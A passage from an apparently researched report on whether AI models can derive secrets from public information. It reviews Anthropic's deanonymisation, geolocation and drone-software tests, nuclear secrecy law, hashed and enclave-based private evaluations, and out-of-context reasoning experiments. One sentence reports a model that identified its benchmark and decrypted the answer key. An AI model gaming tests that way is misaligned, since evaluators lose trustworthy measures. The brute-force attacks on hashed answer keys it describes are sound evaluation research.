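Comparing answers with the web is a sensible way to judge added risk, but it limits what the tests could discover about derivation. If a model had written something that was absent from the web, the testers would have needed an answer key to tell whether it was a correct inference or an invention. They did give early access to Spiez Laboratory, a government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, whose specialists may have been able to judge answers that a university team could not.

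Xu and colleagues also report scores on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. The smaller final model scored 53.4 per cent and the larger one 56.9 per cent, while random guessing would score 25 per cent. WMDP mainly tests whether a model can recall and apply specialist knowledge, and the questions may also have been in a model's training text.

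Apertus would suit a test of derivation better than stronger commercial models in one way, because its makers have published the training data. A tester who knew a real secret could search that data for any document that stated it. The search would be enormous, since the first version alone was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but for most commercial models only the developer could attempt it.

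### Anthropic's intelligence tasks

Anthropic relied on NNSA to test Claude's nuclear knowledge, but its own staff built tests of other military skills. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests of whether models can identify and locate people from fragments of information, and whether they can write software for weapons. The tasks contained nothing secret, so Anthropic could publish scores, which it did not do for NNSA's pilot.

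The intelligence tests respond to a concern similar to the one about the compilation effect. Anthropic argues that what protects many people and facilities "is not secrecy so much as cost". The data that would expose them is often free or cheap, but trained analysts have to search through it and connect it.

In one task, models had to decide which social media accounts belonged to the same person. Anthropic used a model to generate posts for 200 exercises about two fictional protest movements, set in Mexico City and Kolkata. There were 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard exercises, and the harder ones had more accounts or fewer clues. Anthropic scored the answers by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of proposed links that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real links that the model finds:

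F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If there are 16 real links and a model proposes ten, eight of them correct, its precision is 0.8, its recall (in the statistical sense, not memory) is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

Claude Mythos Preview came closest to the best possible score at every difficulty level. It took about 11 minutes to complete an exercise of median length, around 37,000 words. A human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read that much. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium exercises but fell behind on the hard ones.

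This is a test of derivation because no single post stated the answers, and a model could not have remembered them, since the posts and the people in them were new. Anthropic's generator also supplied an answer key that did not depend on any government. But a model wrote the clues into the posts, and real people who want to stay anonymous may leave fewer clues or misleading ones. Anthropic concedes that the posts were repetitive and unnatural, and it treats the results as a comparison between models, not as a measure of how well they would do on real accounts.

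Two other tasks used real data. In one, models had to identify where photographs from a collection of 6,000 Flickr pictures were taken, without seeing their location tags. In the other, they had to estimate where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of each person's posts. The posts came from a public dataset from 2010, and the models had a search tool.

| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Twitter users: median error |
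|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Locating a photograph takes both knowledge of the world and inference. One picture showed a pub called the Stags Head. A better-known pub of that name in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which answered Melbourne and Wellington. Mythos 5 used other clues in the picture and correctly answered Cape Town. Anthropic attributes the gap between the models to better vision and more knowledge of the world, so a higher score on this test does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

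Anthropic describes the best models as approaching superhuman performance at locating photographs. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 km. However, the players saw different pictures from the models. Theirs were taken from roads, and they could look around the scene. Uploaded photographs often show landmarks, which may be easier to place than an ordinary stretch of road. The comparison suggests that the models are very good, but it doesn't establish how much better they are than people at the same task.

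### Checking for recall

The models might have seen the Flickr pictures and their tags in training, so Anthropic also tested them on pictures from after the models' training data ended. The results had a similar distribution, which is good evidence that the models did not just remember where the pictures were taken.

To check whether the models had memorised the Twitter dataset, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users. No model located the users, and the models' median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, larger than the 677 km from always guessing New York. A monitor also blocked web searches that contained a pseudonym or an exact quote from a post. Anthropic concluded that the test measures inference from the posts rather than recall.

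The conclusion is plausible, but a test with pseudonyms alone would miss one kind of memorisation. A model could have memorised the link between a post's wording and a location without remembering the pseudonym that the dataset's makers had assigned. Anthropic could have checked for this by rewording the posts and seeing if the errors grew, or by using posts written after training, as it did with the photographs.

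Anthropic's study of the most accurate answers is more informative than the averages. At least one of the six models it tested reliably placed 135 users, about 8 per cent of them, within a kilometre of home. It sorted these cases by what had given the person away:

- In 95 cases, the user had mentioned a street, a named venue, a student residence or something equally specific. The model only had to connect the name with its place on a map, which is the joining of stated facts.
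- In 17 cases, there was no such mention, and the model used dialect, slang, bus and train lines, sports teams or local events. This is the inference of an unstated fact.
- The other 23 were probably luck. The model identified the right city, guessed its centre, and the user happened to live near there.

By this count, the models located about 1 per cent of the users to within a kilometre by inference from indirect clues alone. That share is small but could be a great many people on a large platform, and the models located most of the other users to within some tens of kilometres. Anthropic also thinks that its restrictions on searching and on identifying users held the models back. Counting all 135 as derivations would have overstated the number of the most demanding kind by a factor of eight.

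### Anthropic's weapons tasks

Anthropic's weapons tests concern engineering: models wrote software to fly a simulated drone, then revised it after each test flight. When the task was to reach a vehicle, Opus 5 succeeded on 80 per cent of launches in the easiest setting and on 20 per cent of 540 launches across all nine settings. The overall success rate was 13 per cent for Mythos Preview, 1.6 per cent for Kimi K3 and 0.7 per cent for Sonnet 5. No model consistently solved the hardest settings. Two other tasks, dropping a load on a target and navigating with unreliable satellite signals, also became too difficult for most models as conditions worsened.

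These tasks measure how well a model applies known methods. The strongest model did well partly because it used established control techniques earlier and tested its code in its own small simulation before using up a launch. Each flight then gave it a result that was in no public source. A good score therefore does not show that a model could work out how an existing secret weapon behaves.

The ability to develop guidance software may still matter more for security than the ability to derive classified knowledge, because someone who can develop adequate software has less need to know what is inside a classified system. Anthropic warns that its simulations are far simpler than reality and that it did not measure how much a model helps a person. It also considers the scores a lower bound on what the models can do, because they had no internet access and no human partner.

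### Unclassified text and classified output

Analysts at The Research and Analysis Center, part of US Army Futures Command, fine-tuned three versions of a language model, TRACLM, on the Army's published regulations, manuals and orders. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, judged it "very unlikely" that TRACLM would produce content of a higher classification, because its training data were all unclassified and public. They also warned that classification by compilation is a risk with all language models, and invited other researchers to measure it.

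The judgement is sound for recall, since a model can't repeat a secret it never read. The AI Now Institute reports a similar argument by Heidy Khlaaf about Claude and nuclear secrets. But the judgement also assumes that a model couldn't derive a secret, which is what a test would need to establish. Reviewers had cleared each Army document for release, but they may not have considered the documents together. The collection contained 4,329 documents, which makes about 9.4 million pairs and 13.5 billion groups of three. No reviewer could check every combination, and if a secret followed from one of them, the model would have had all the information needed to derive it.

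Even the part about recall is weaker than it sounds, because the models were not trained only on Army documents. Ruiz and Sell started from general models that other organisations had trained largely on internet text, which may include leaks. For the third version, they also added about 300,000 questions and answers from an open-source collection. Some of these contained the statement that OpenAI had created the model, and nobody removed them before training, so the output of TRACLM-v3 sometimes includes the same false statement. The error is harmless, but it shows that text the developers had not noticed could affect the output.

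Ruiz and Sell tested the models with MilBench, a set of multiple-choice tests that includes 577 questions from Army courses. The first version scored 31 per cent on these questions, the second 58 per cent and the third 70 per cent. Meta's Llama 3, a general model of similar size without the Army training, scored 73 per cent. The questions are mostly about published doctrine, so they measure recall. Some came from online study guides, which a model trained on web pages may have seen. MilBench was not designed to test whether models can derive classified information, and a perfect score on it would not affect the judgement that classified output is unlikely.

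TRACLM could be a practical subject for testing whether a model derives classified answers by combining public documents, because its last training run took 26 hours on a workstation with four graphics processors. If a cleared reviewer found that the model gave a classified answer that seemed to combine a manual with a supply bulletin, the researchers could retrain it without the bulletin. If it then stopped giving the answer, the bulletin had probably contributed something essential; otherwise, the answer had come from elsewhere. They would need several runs, since training involves chance. They would also need someone who can recognise the secret, and the Army has such people while a university does not. Failure would be weak evidence about much larger models, which might make connections that TRACLM misses.

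### Studying facilities instead of weapons

The Frontier Model Forum concluded that developers can't solve this problem on their own. In 2025 it held workshops on nuclear risk with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. In January 2026 it reported that without realistic, detailed information about threats and vulnerabilities, developers struggle to understand how harm might occur, design tests of dangerous abilities and set meaningful thresholds. Zhang and Henderson, writing about the Atomic Energy Act, similarly ask how a model's creators can know about such risks.

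A threshold is especially difficult to set without knowing the classified answers. Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards once a model can answer half the nuclear questions on a test. A model could reach that score long before it was dangerous if the questions all concern public engineering, or it could be dangerous and still fall short if they omit the one step that makes a weapon possible. Only someone who knows which step that is can tell the developer where to set the threshold.

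The Forum therefore turned from weapon design to the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials. Its experts considered the most serious outcomes to be theft of material usable in a device and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. Both require access to a physical site with fences, guards and protected control systems.

This change has advantages. The Forum considers high-quality nuclear material, not knowledge, to be the main obstacle for someone who wants a weapon, so protecting the material addresses the harm more directly. Guidance on protecting sites is partly public, and specialists can describe believable threats to developers without revealing any one site's details. Site operators can also act on the findings by strengthening a barrier or publishing less, but they can't change the physics of a weapon.

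The trade-off is that the Forum does not test whether a model can derive weapon secrets. A model might plan a theft badly but still work out a classified design principle, or it might help a thief without any ability in physics. Results about sites would therefore be weak evidence about whether models can reason their way to such secrets, and they could not settle how much a state that already has material might learn from a model.

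Secrecy also limits the new question more than the proposal suggests. The Forum itself notes that much of the critical information about protocols, weak points and threat scenarios is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the site. A tester who asks a model for the weak point of a real plant doesn't have the correct answer, just as she wouldn't for a weapon, so she may not know whether a convincing reply is cause for alarm.

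The Forum's experts also worried about derivation, specifically that a model could combine scattered public data into "novel inferences" about a site's operations, layout or suppliers. This is the compilation effect applied to physical sites. The experts pointed out that people once had to request much of this information and work through it by hand, and that the industry's openness may have been less risky then.

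A tester without access to classified material can build a substitute for it. She could write several hundred documents about an invented warehouse, scatter clues to its delivery day among them, and ask a model to work out the day. She would know the answer, decide what counted as secret, recognise a plausible mistake, and know how many clues a solver had to combine. She still would not know whether a real site leaves that many clues in public. The site's operators could find out only by searching their own public record.

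## Questions and answers that may themselves be secret

Scientists normally publish the questions, answers and results of a test so that others can check them. Someone who tests whether a model can derive secrets may be unable to publish any of these. The law may forbid her to share a correct answer, and even her questions can reveal what a government is hiding.

### Can a model's output be Restricted Data?

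Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a language model's output could be Restricted Data even if the model put it together entirely from public sources, because the Atomic Energy Act's definition has no exception for information worked out independently. Whether communicating such information is a crime depends on the person's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who passes it on intending to injure the United States, or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation, can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will serve one of those ends faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. The section applies to people who hold the information "lawfully or unlawfully", so having derived it honestly is not a defence in itself.

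Zhang and Henderson liken a model that combines public facts to Howard Morland's article for *The Progressive*, and they interpret the Act as creating a high chance of liability. They write as if the model itself would be liable, but a program can't be a defendant, so liability would presumably fall on its developer or whoever passed the answer on. They also say that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer in order to evaluate a model's outputs.

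Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and uses to produce its answers. If a developer lets anyone download the weights, and users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, Zhang and Henderson think the weights may themselves be "born secret". If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs are. This reasoning fits a model that recalls a secret better than one that derives it. A model that had memorised a leaked document would hold the secret somewhere in its weights, but a model that derived the same fact might hold only ordinary physics and some skill in combining it. Zhang and Henderson recognise part of this difficulty when they ask at what point a synthesis of information becomes classified.

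On intent, Zhang and Henderson read the *Progressive* ruling as assuming that the publisher had "reason to believe" once the judge found the article potentially harmful. By analogy, a developer that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models could hardly claim to be unaware of them. But the judge was deciding on a temporary injunction, not a criminal charge, and a developer can warn about future models without having reason to believe that a particular answer will do harm. The analogy would also count against the developers that are most open about risks. Zhang and Henderson note that the ruling is not binding.

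No court appears to have decided whether a model's output or weights can be Restricted Data, or who "communicates" that data when a model answers a user's question. The constitutional position is also unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think that classifying AI research would be a classic "prior restraint", a ban imposed before publication. Just Security, a law and policy website, describes a similar problem in export law, where models can probably generate military technical data that the rules control.

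### Rules without thresholds

Department of Energy regulations leave the status of a private tester's results unclear. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data. Officials presume that new information that fits the definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification decides. But when a private person generates the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, and only in writing. The department must then announce the classification in the Federal Register, though it need not give details. A transcript on a university computer could therefore be secret under the Act from the moment it is generated, before anyone has made the written decision that the regulations require.

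The Director must also consider whether a fact is so widely known, or so readily apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would undermine the classification system's credibility. A tester might argue that a fact is readily apparent if several cheap models can derive it. It is unclear whether the department would accept a model as a knowledgeable observer.

Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to tell developers how to test for them. A few large companies can settle these questions privately with officials, but smaller ones need a known procedure. They consider this most urgent for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back once released. They warn that federal law may override state attempts to regulate nuclear information from AI.

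By mid-2026 the government had no concrete thresholds for blocking a model's release, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which concerned a dispute over cyber risks. The government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene at a later stage.

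### When the experiment succeeds

Suppose a university researcher gets a model to derive Marrow Creek's yearly output. Her figure matches a classified fact, but the executive order does not classify her notes, because the government neither owns nor controls them. She would not have that protection if her work were about nuclear weapons, and succeeding could leave her in a difficult position.

The researcher would not know whether the model's answer was right. If it was, sending it to a co-author, a journal or the model's developer might count as communicating Restricted Data. She has no wish to injure anyone, but she probably explained in her research proposal that correct answers would be dangerous, and a prosecutor could cite that as evidence of "reason to believe".

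A cleared friend could not safely tell her whether the answer was right either. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* makes it a separate offence for current and former officials and contractors to knowingly pass such data to an unauthorised person, and confirming the answer might count as doing so. She could submit the transcript to the Department of Energy. If the Secretary classified it, she would no longer be free to publish it, but she would learn that the model was probably close. If the department did nothing, she would not know whether the answer was wrong or just harmless.

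Failed experiments are much easier to publish than successful ones, which could distort the public record. If 20 teams tested whether models could derive nuclear secrets, and the five that succeeded kept quiet, readers would see only the 15 failures. The lack of published successes is therefore weak evidence that models can't derive these secrets.

To repeat the experiment, another team would need the researcher's prompts and source documents. Anyone who had those could derive the secret too, even if she published her method without the answer.

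### What a question gives away

The test question "How many tents did Marrow Creek send to its northern depot in March?" reveals that the depot exists, that the works supplies it, and that somebody thinks the March shipment is important. A multiple-choice version also narrows the number of tents to four possibilities.

A set of questions reveals its writers' priorities. If 15 of 40 questions are about waterproofing, a foreign army knows where to direct its research. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), which proposes a way to publish tests with hidden answers, calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. It mentions militants who began to work on biological weapons only after their enemies had repeatedly warned that such weapons were simple to produce.

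One author of high-stakes evaluations considered this the biggest problem in the field. In an online discussion, the author said that the questions themselves contain too much dangerous information, even without answers. Mixing them with many less relevant questions would help if readers could not tell which ones mattered. But the author thought that many questions would still be unsafe among any plausible number of distractors. For example, even among a thousand questions about pegs, the question about the northern depot reveals that the depot exists.

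Distractors also make the score harder to interpret. Bricman considers a test in which only 10 per cent of the questions are sensitive. A model could score 90 per cent while missing every sensitive question, or 10 per cent by answering only those correctly. He thinks both outcomes may be extremely unlikely. They would be if mistakes fell at random, but sensitive questions are probably harder than the others, so a model could easily do well overall and poorly on the sensitive questions. The test's makers could use a private list to score the sensitive questions separately, but the public would then have to trust their figure.

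An official who comments on an answer reveals more than the question did. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy or classification status of such information when they see it in open literature. The stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the publication. A short series of comments can reveal an exact number. If an examiner says only whether each guess is too high or too low, a tester can find one number among 10,000 within 14 guesses.

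Test scores can leak answers in a similar way. Someone who can submit answers repeatedly can check one by changing it and seeing whether the total goes up or down. Bricman therefore found no simple way to reveal how many answers were right without revealing which ones.

### Publishing a hash of the answer

Bricman's protocol uses a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a fixed procedure calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. A tiny change in the text produces a completely different hash, so the hashes of "60000" and "60,000" would have nothing recognisable in common.

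The protocol has four steps:

1. Several experts each write questions and answers. They combine every answer with its question, hash the result, and send the questions and hashes to an organiser, whom Bricman calls the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer those they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and return their answers as hashes.
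3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, along with those on which their hashes disagree. The auditor can do this without reading a single answer.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A tester puts a question to a model, hashes the reply in the same way and checks whether it matches.

At Marrow Creek, three retired managers might independently hash "60000". The auditor would see three identical strings and keep the question. A tester could then hash her model's answer on her own computer, without telling the managers or the army. If the model replied "60000", she would get the same string and know that the answer was right, but if it replied "48000", she would learn only that it was wrong.

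A match confirms the answer but not how the model found it. The agreement step also removes facts that only one expert knows, which may include some of the best-kept secrets. If all the experts learned the same mistake, the auditor would publish its hash as the correct answer.

### Searching for the hidden answer

Nobody can reverse a hash, but an attacker can hash every possible answer until one matches. If there are 10,000 possible answers and each takes one second to hash, trying them all takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes. On average, the attacker would find the answer in half that time.

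Bricman's main defence is to make each hash slow to calculate. He describes a setting at which one core of an ordinary processor takes about a minute per hash. An honest tester can still check 40 answers in 40 minutes, but an attacker's search takes 60 times as long as it would at one second per hash. The attacker can recover much of that time by using more processors.

| Hidden answer | Possible answers | One second each | One minute each | One minute each, on 100 cores |
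|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 seconds | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Yearly output up to 200,000 tents, to the nearest thousand | 200 | 3 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| A number from 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 7 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| One item from a catalogue of a million | 1,000,000 | 12 days | 1.9 years | 7 days |

Hashing each answer together with its question forces an attacker to search separately for every question. But 100 cores could still find all the answers to 40 questions, each with 10,000 possibilities, in less than three days. Hashing therefore offers little protection for numbers and dates, which are many of the secrets a government would want to test.

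A language model can shorten the search by suggesting which answers to try first. If a model gives the correct answer once in 50 attempts, a spy can check all 50 replies against the published hash in 50 minutes, even at the slow setting. The test would then make an unreliable model useful by showing which reply is correct. Bricman accepts that the protocol cannot stop an attacker with unlimited resources, and aims only to make the search require enough resources that other routes look better.

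This is a reasonable aim for material that is merely sensitive, but publishing classified answers in this form is harder to justify. The hash confirms a correct guess to anyone who makes one, which the Department of Energy forbids its people to do. Cleared experts would probably need official permission, and an agency is unlikely to give it if a week of computing can recover the answer.

The model's answer must also match the experts' answer exactly. If the experts hash "60000" and the model replies "about 60,000 tents a year", the strings differ and the model fails. The experts can prescribe a format, such as digits only, rounded to the nearest thousand, but rounding leaves an attacker fewer possible answers to search. Bricman recommends questions whose answers are obscure and unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical.

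The protocol also gives no partial credit. A model that estimates 59,800 tents from the canvas supply has made a better inference than one that guesses six, but both fail because neither answer matches the hash of the exact figure. This makes the protocol a poor measure of inference, where a good answer is often an estimate. Bricman considers the lack of partial credit an advantage, because someone training a model to find dangerous answers gets no signal that it is getting closer.

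A developer can also lie about its score, since it runs the test in private. Bricman suggests that developers may one day be able to prove cryptographically that a particular model achieved a particular result, but he says the necessary tools are at an early stage.

Encrypting the answers instead would let anyone with the key recover them. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model identified the web-browsing test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company lowered the model's scores slightly after finding "unintended solutions".

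### Giving the test to a third party

The evaluation author who worried about dangerous questions proposed a different arrangement, similar to escrow in a house sale. The evaluator would send the questions and the developer would send a copy of the model to an organisation that both trusted. The organisation would run the test on a secure computer, report the result, and prove that it had deleted everything.

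This avoids most of the problems with hashes. An attacker has no public string to search against, and a person can read the replies and decide that 59,800 is close enough. The organisation can also vouch for the score. But outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test, and the organisation would need clearances if the questions were classified. Moving a very large model can also be difficult, so participants in the discussion considered sending an inspector to the developer's data centre instead.

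In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) replaced the trusted organisation with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt the data in memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The chips also sign a hash of the software they are running, so before sending any data, both parties can check that it is the program they agreed on. The model then answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the agreed results leave it.

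The first pilot with both a proprietary model and a private test ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts covered nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, among other subjects. Staff at AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, decrypted and judged the outputs. In a separate trial, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

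The guarantee depends on the chip maker and the cloud company not colluding against the users. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud and helped verify what the enclave was running. Some of its code was too difficult to open for inspection, which AVERI knew when it accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Their pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run such a test without exchanging their secrets, but a government would want stronger assurances before entering classified questions.

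### Inventing the questions

Testers can avoid secrecy altogether by using an invented subject, much as NNSA and Anthropic used synthetic prompts to test their nuclear classifier. They can then give partial credit and publish the documents, questions and full answer key. Anyone can check the marking, and other teams can repeat the test without a security clearance, a secure enclave or legal advice.

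If testers publish everything, however, later models may be trained on the answer key. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Testers can't simply replace a real secret once it has leaked, but if the factory is invented, they can publish the program that generates the documents and use it to produce a new factory, with a different output and different clues, for every model they test.

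## Experiments in which the hidden answer can be checked

Testers can apply the idea behind a classified test to harmless facts, which lets them publish the answer key. Each fact must not be stated in any text available to the model, but the model must have clues from which it could work out the fact. Researchers have done this with cities, coins and the private affairs of invented companies. Declassified government secrets could serve the same purpose.

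### A city known only by its distances

Abram Demski's example of triangulation, in which a model identified Paris from distances alone, comes from *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024). They wanted to know whether a model could still infer a dangerous fact after a developer had removed every explicit statement of it from the training data.

They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. A hidden fact *z* determines a set of training documents *D*, each of which gives only indirect evidence of *z*. After training on *D*, the model answers questions that differ in form from the documents and that it can answer well only if it has learned *z*. The reasoning is inductive because the model has to combine many observations. It is out of context because the prompt contains none of the documents, and the model has to reply without writing out any steps.

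The city experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers picked Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a meaningless code such as "City 50337".
2. For each coded city they chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away and generated questions about distance and compass direction, in five phrasings each. With some comparisons among the coded cities, this made 5,045 examples per city.
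3. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded it, so that the model could not simply match it with a distance it had memorised.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on all 25,225 examples. They did this ten times, with different codes, phrasings and known cities.
5. They asked each fine-tuned model which city a code stood for, which country it was in and what people ate there.

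A single example reveals very little, because a distance of 16,900 km from Sydney fits every point on a circle around Sydney. If the distances were exact, a second would usually leave two points, where the circles cross, and a third would rule out one of them. The added error turns each circle into a band about 500 km wide, so it takes many distances to narrow the city down.

With no options to choose from, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. The food question was harder because the examples never mentioned a country. It offered one dish from the right country and four from nearby countries, and the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

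A model might also answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. The researchers therefore measured how often the models named each city when asked about the other codes, and found that they named it much more often when it was the correct answer. They also put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 instead of training on them. It did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the cities during training and were not recalling separate distances when asked. Reasoning in writing might have helped the ordinary model, but the researchers did not allow it.

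Two features of the set-up made the task easier than finding a real secret. First, a standing instruction said that a company had encoded real cities and that the model had access to their names. This revealed that there was something to identify and that it was a city. Second, all five cities are very well known. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models tended to answer Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish towns. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. If a more famous tent factory stood near Marrow Creek, a model might similarly attribute Marrow Creek's canvas to it.

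### Coins and functions

Treutlein and colleagues tried four other tasks, with these results:

| Each training example contained | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function, such as *x* + 14 | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
| One toss of a named coin | How strongly the coin favours heads or tails | GPT-3.5 could tell which way a coin leaned but not whether it was fair; GPT-4 could do both |
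| Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each variable | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent |
| Three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | Which two of five functions had produced the data | GPT-3.5 did poorly, but better than guessing |

The coin task measures how much evidence a model can combine. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Over *n* tosses, the share of heads typically strays from the true value by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.458/√*n* for the first coin and 0.4/√*n* for the second. To be right nine times in ten about either coin, an observer needs

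0.1 ≥ 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4)/√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 121.

Treutlein and colleagues put the minimum at 122. When they asked the models which coin it was, every model preferred the answer "80 per cent", whichever coin it had trained on, but the preference was stronger after training on the 80 per cent coin. The researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by the strength of this preference alone. The models had learned from the evidence but could not report it properly. A tester who scored only their final answers would have missed this, although a spy could hardly exploit it without similar models to compare.

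The task with unnamed functions is the most similar of these to uncovering a real secret, because no label indicated what the model had to work out. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the data almost perfectly but often failed to identify the functions that generated it.

This may not be reasoning. GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris, and each example may only have strengthened the link between that concept and the new code. The result still counts as derivation, but identifying a familiar city is easier than putting together something unfamiliar, such as an unpublished design. Stronger links also don't explain why models that had learned their data so well had difficulty describing what they had learned.

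GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given. On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the training data, so its improvement there came from making better use of what it had learned. Even so, the researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

### What later studies found

Owain Evans, who came up with the idea for these experiments, published a reading list, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, in March 2026. Evans (2026) defines out-of-context reasoning more broadly, as reaching any conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when no reasoning appears in the model's context. His example is asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with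 the list of winners. Evans says that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned or memorised, and that they try to choose questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised.

He also recommends 2025 posts by Ryan Greenblatt, who reported that recent models can combine two or even three facts in this way. Multiplying Marrow Creek's daily rate by its working days also takes two facts, but the model may have barely learned the daily rate, which appears in a single leaflet, whereas a pop star's year of birth appears on thousands of pages.

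Other experiments had more surprising results. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models could then report that their code was insecure. A model that they trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in that century. In both cases the model learned something that the training text did not state, but this was a pattern in its own behaviour, which is quite different from a fact about the outside world, such as one about a factory.

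In a simpler test, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then asked how *a* compares with *c* (*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Performance fell with the complexity of the task, including the number of steps and sources involved.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* reports experiments on five prominent models and argues that one mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. A model associates two ideas and draws a conclusion, whether or not they are related. If texts about Marrow Creek often mention a nearby airfield, the mechanism that produces the right answer might also produce the false answer that the works makes parachutes. Both answers would seem equally confident to a user without the answer key.

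Models still have difficulty when the evidence is in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to infer a hidden arrangement, such as a line, from the prompt and then use it for a new task. The leading reasoning models, which write out their steps, mostly did better than models with downloadable weights but did not fully solve the task. *CL-bench Life* (2026) used messier material, including fragments of conversation and records of people's activity. In its case studies, leading models relied on whatever stood out in the text and missed the less obvious signal.

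Models looked more capable in Anthropic's test with invented social media accounts, but the posts in that test were repetitive, whereas the records in *CL-bench Life* were noisy and incomplete. Real traces of a secret are probably more like the *CL-bench Life* records. However, models have improved since the spring of 2026, so the failures in those case studies may already be out of date.

### Taking a subject out of the training text

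Treutlein and colleagues added clues to a finished model and could not inspect its earlier training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models from scratch and controlled all the training data. They wanted to find out whether a model trained without material on a dangerous subject would still lack knowledge of it, even after someone downloaded and altered the model.

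The researchers used a language model to draw up a list of telling terms from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A weaker version sent suspect documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which let about half of them through. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) on the filtered text, and one on the unfiltered text for comparison.

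The filtered models scored at about chance on biology questions that did not show the alternatives side by side, and their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. They were also hard to teach the subject afterwards using about 300 million tokens of text similar to what the filter had removed.

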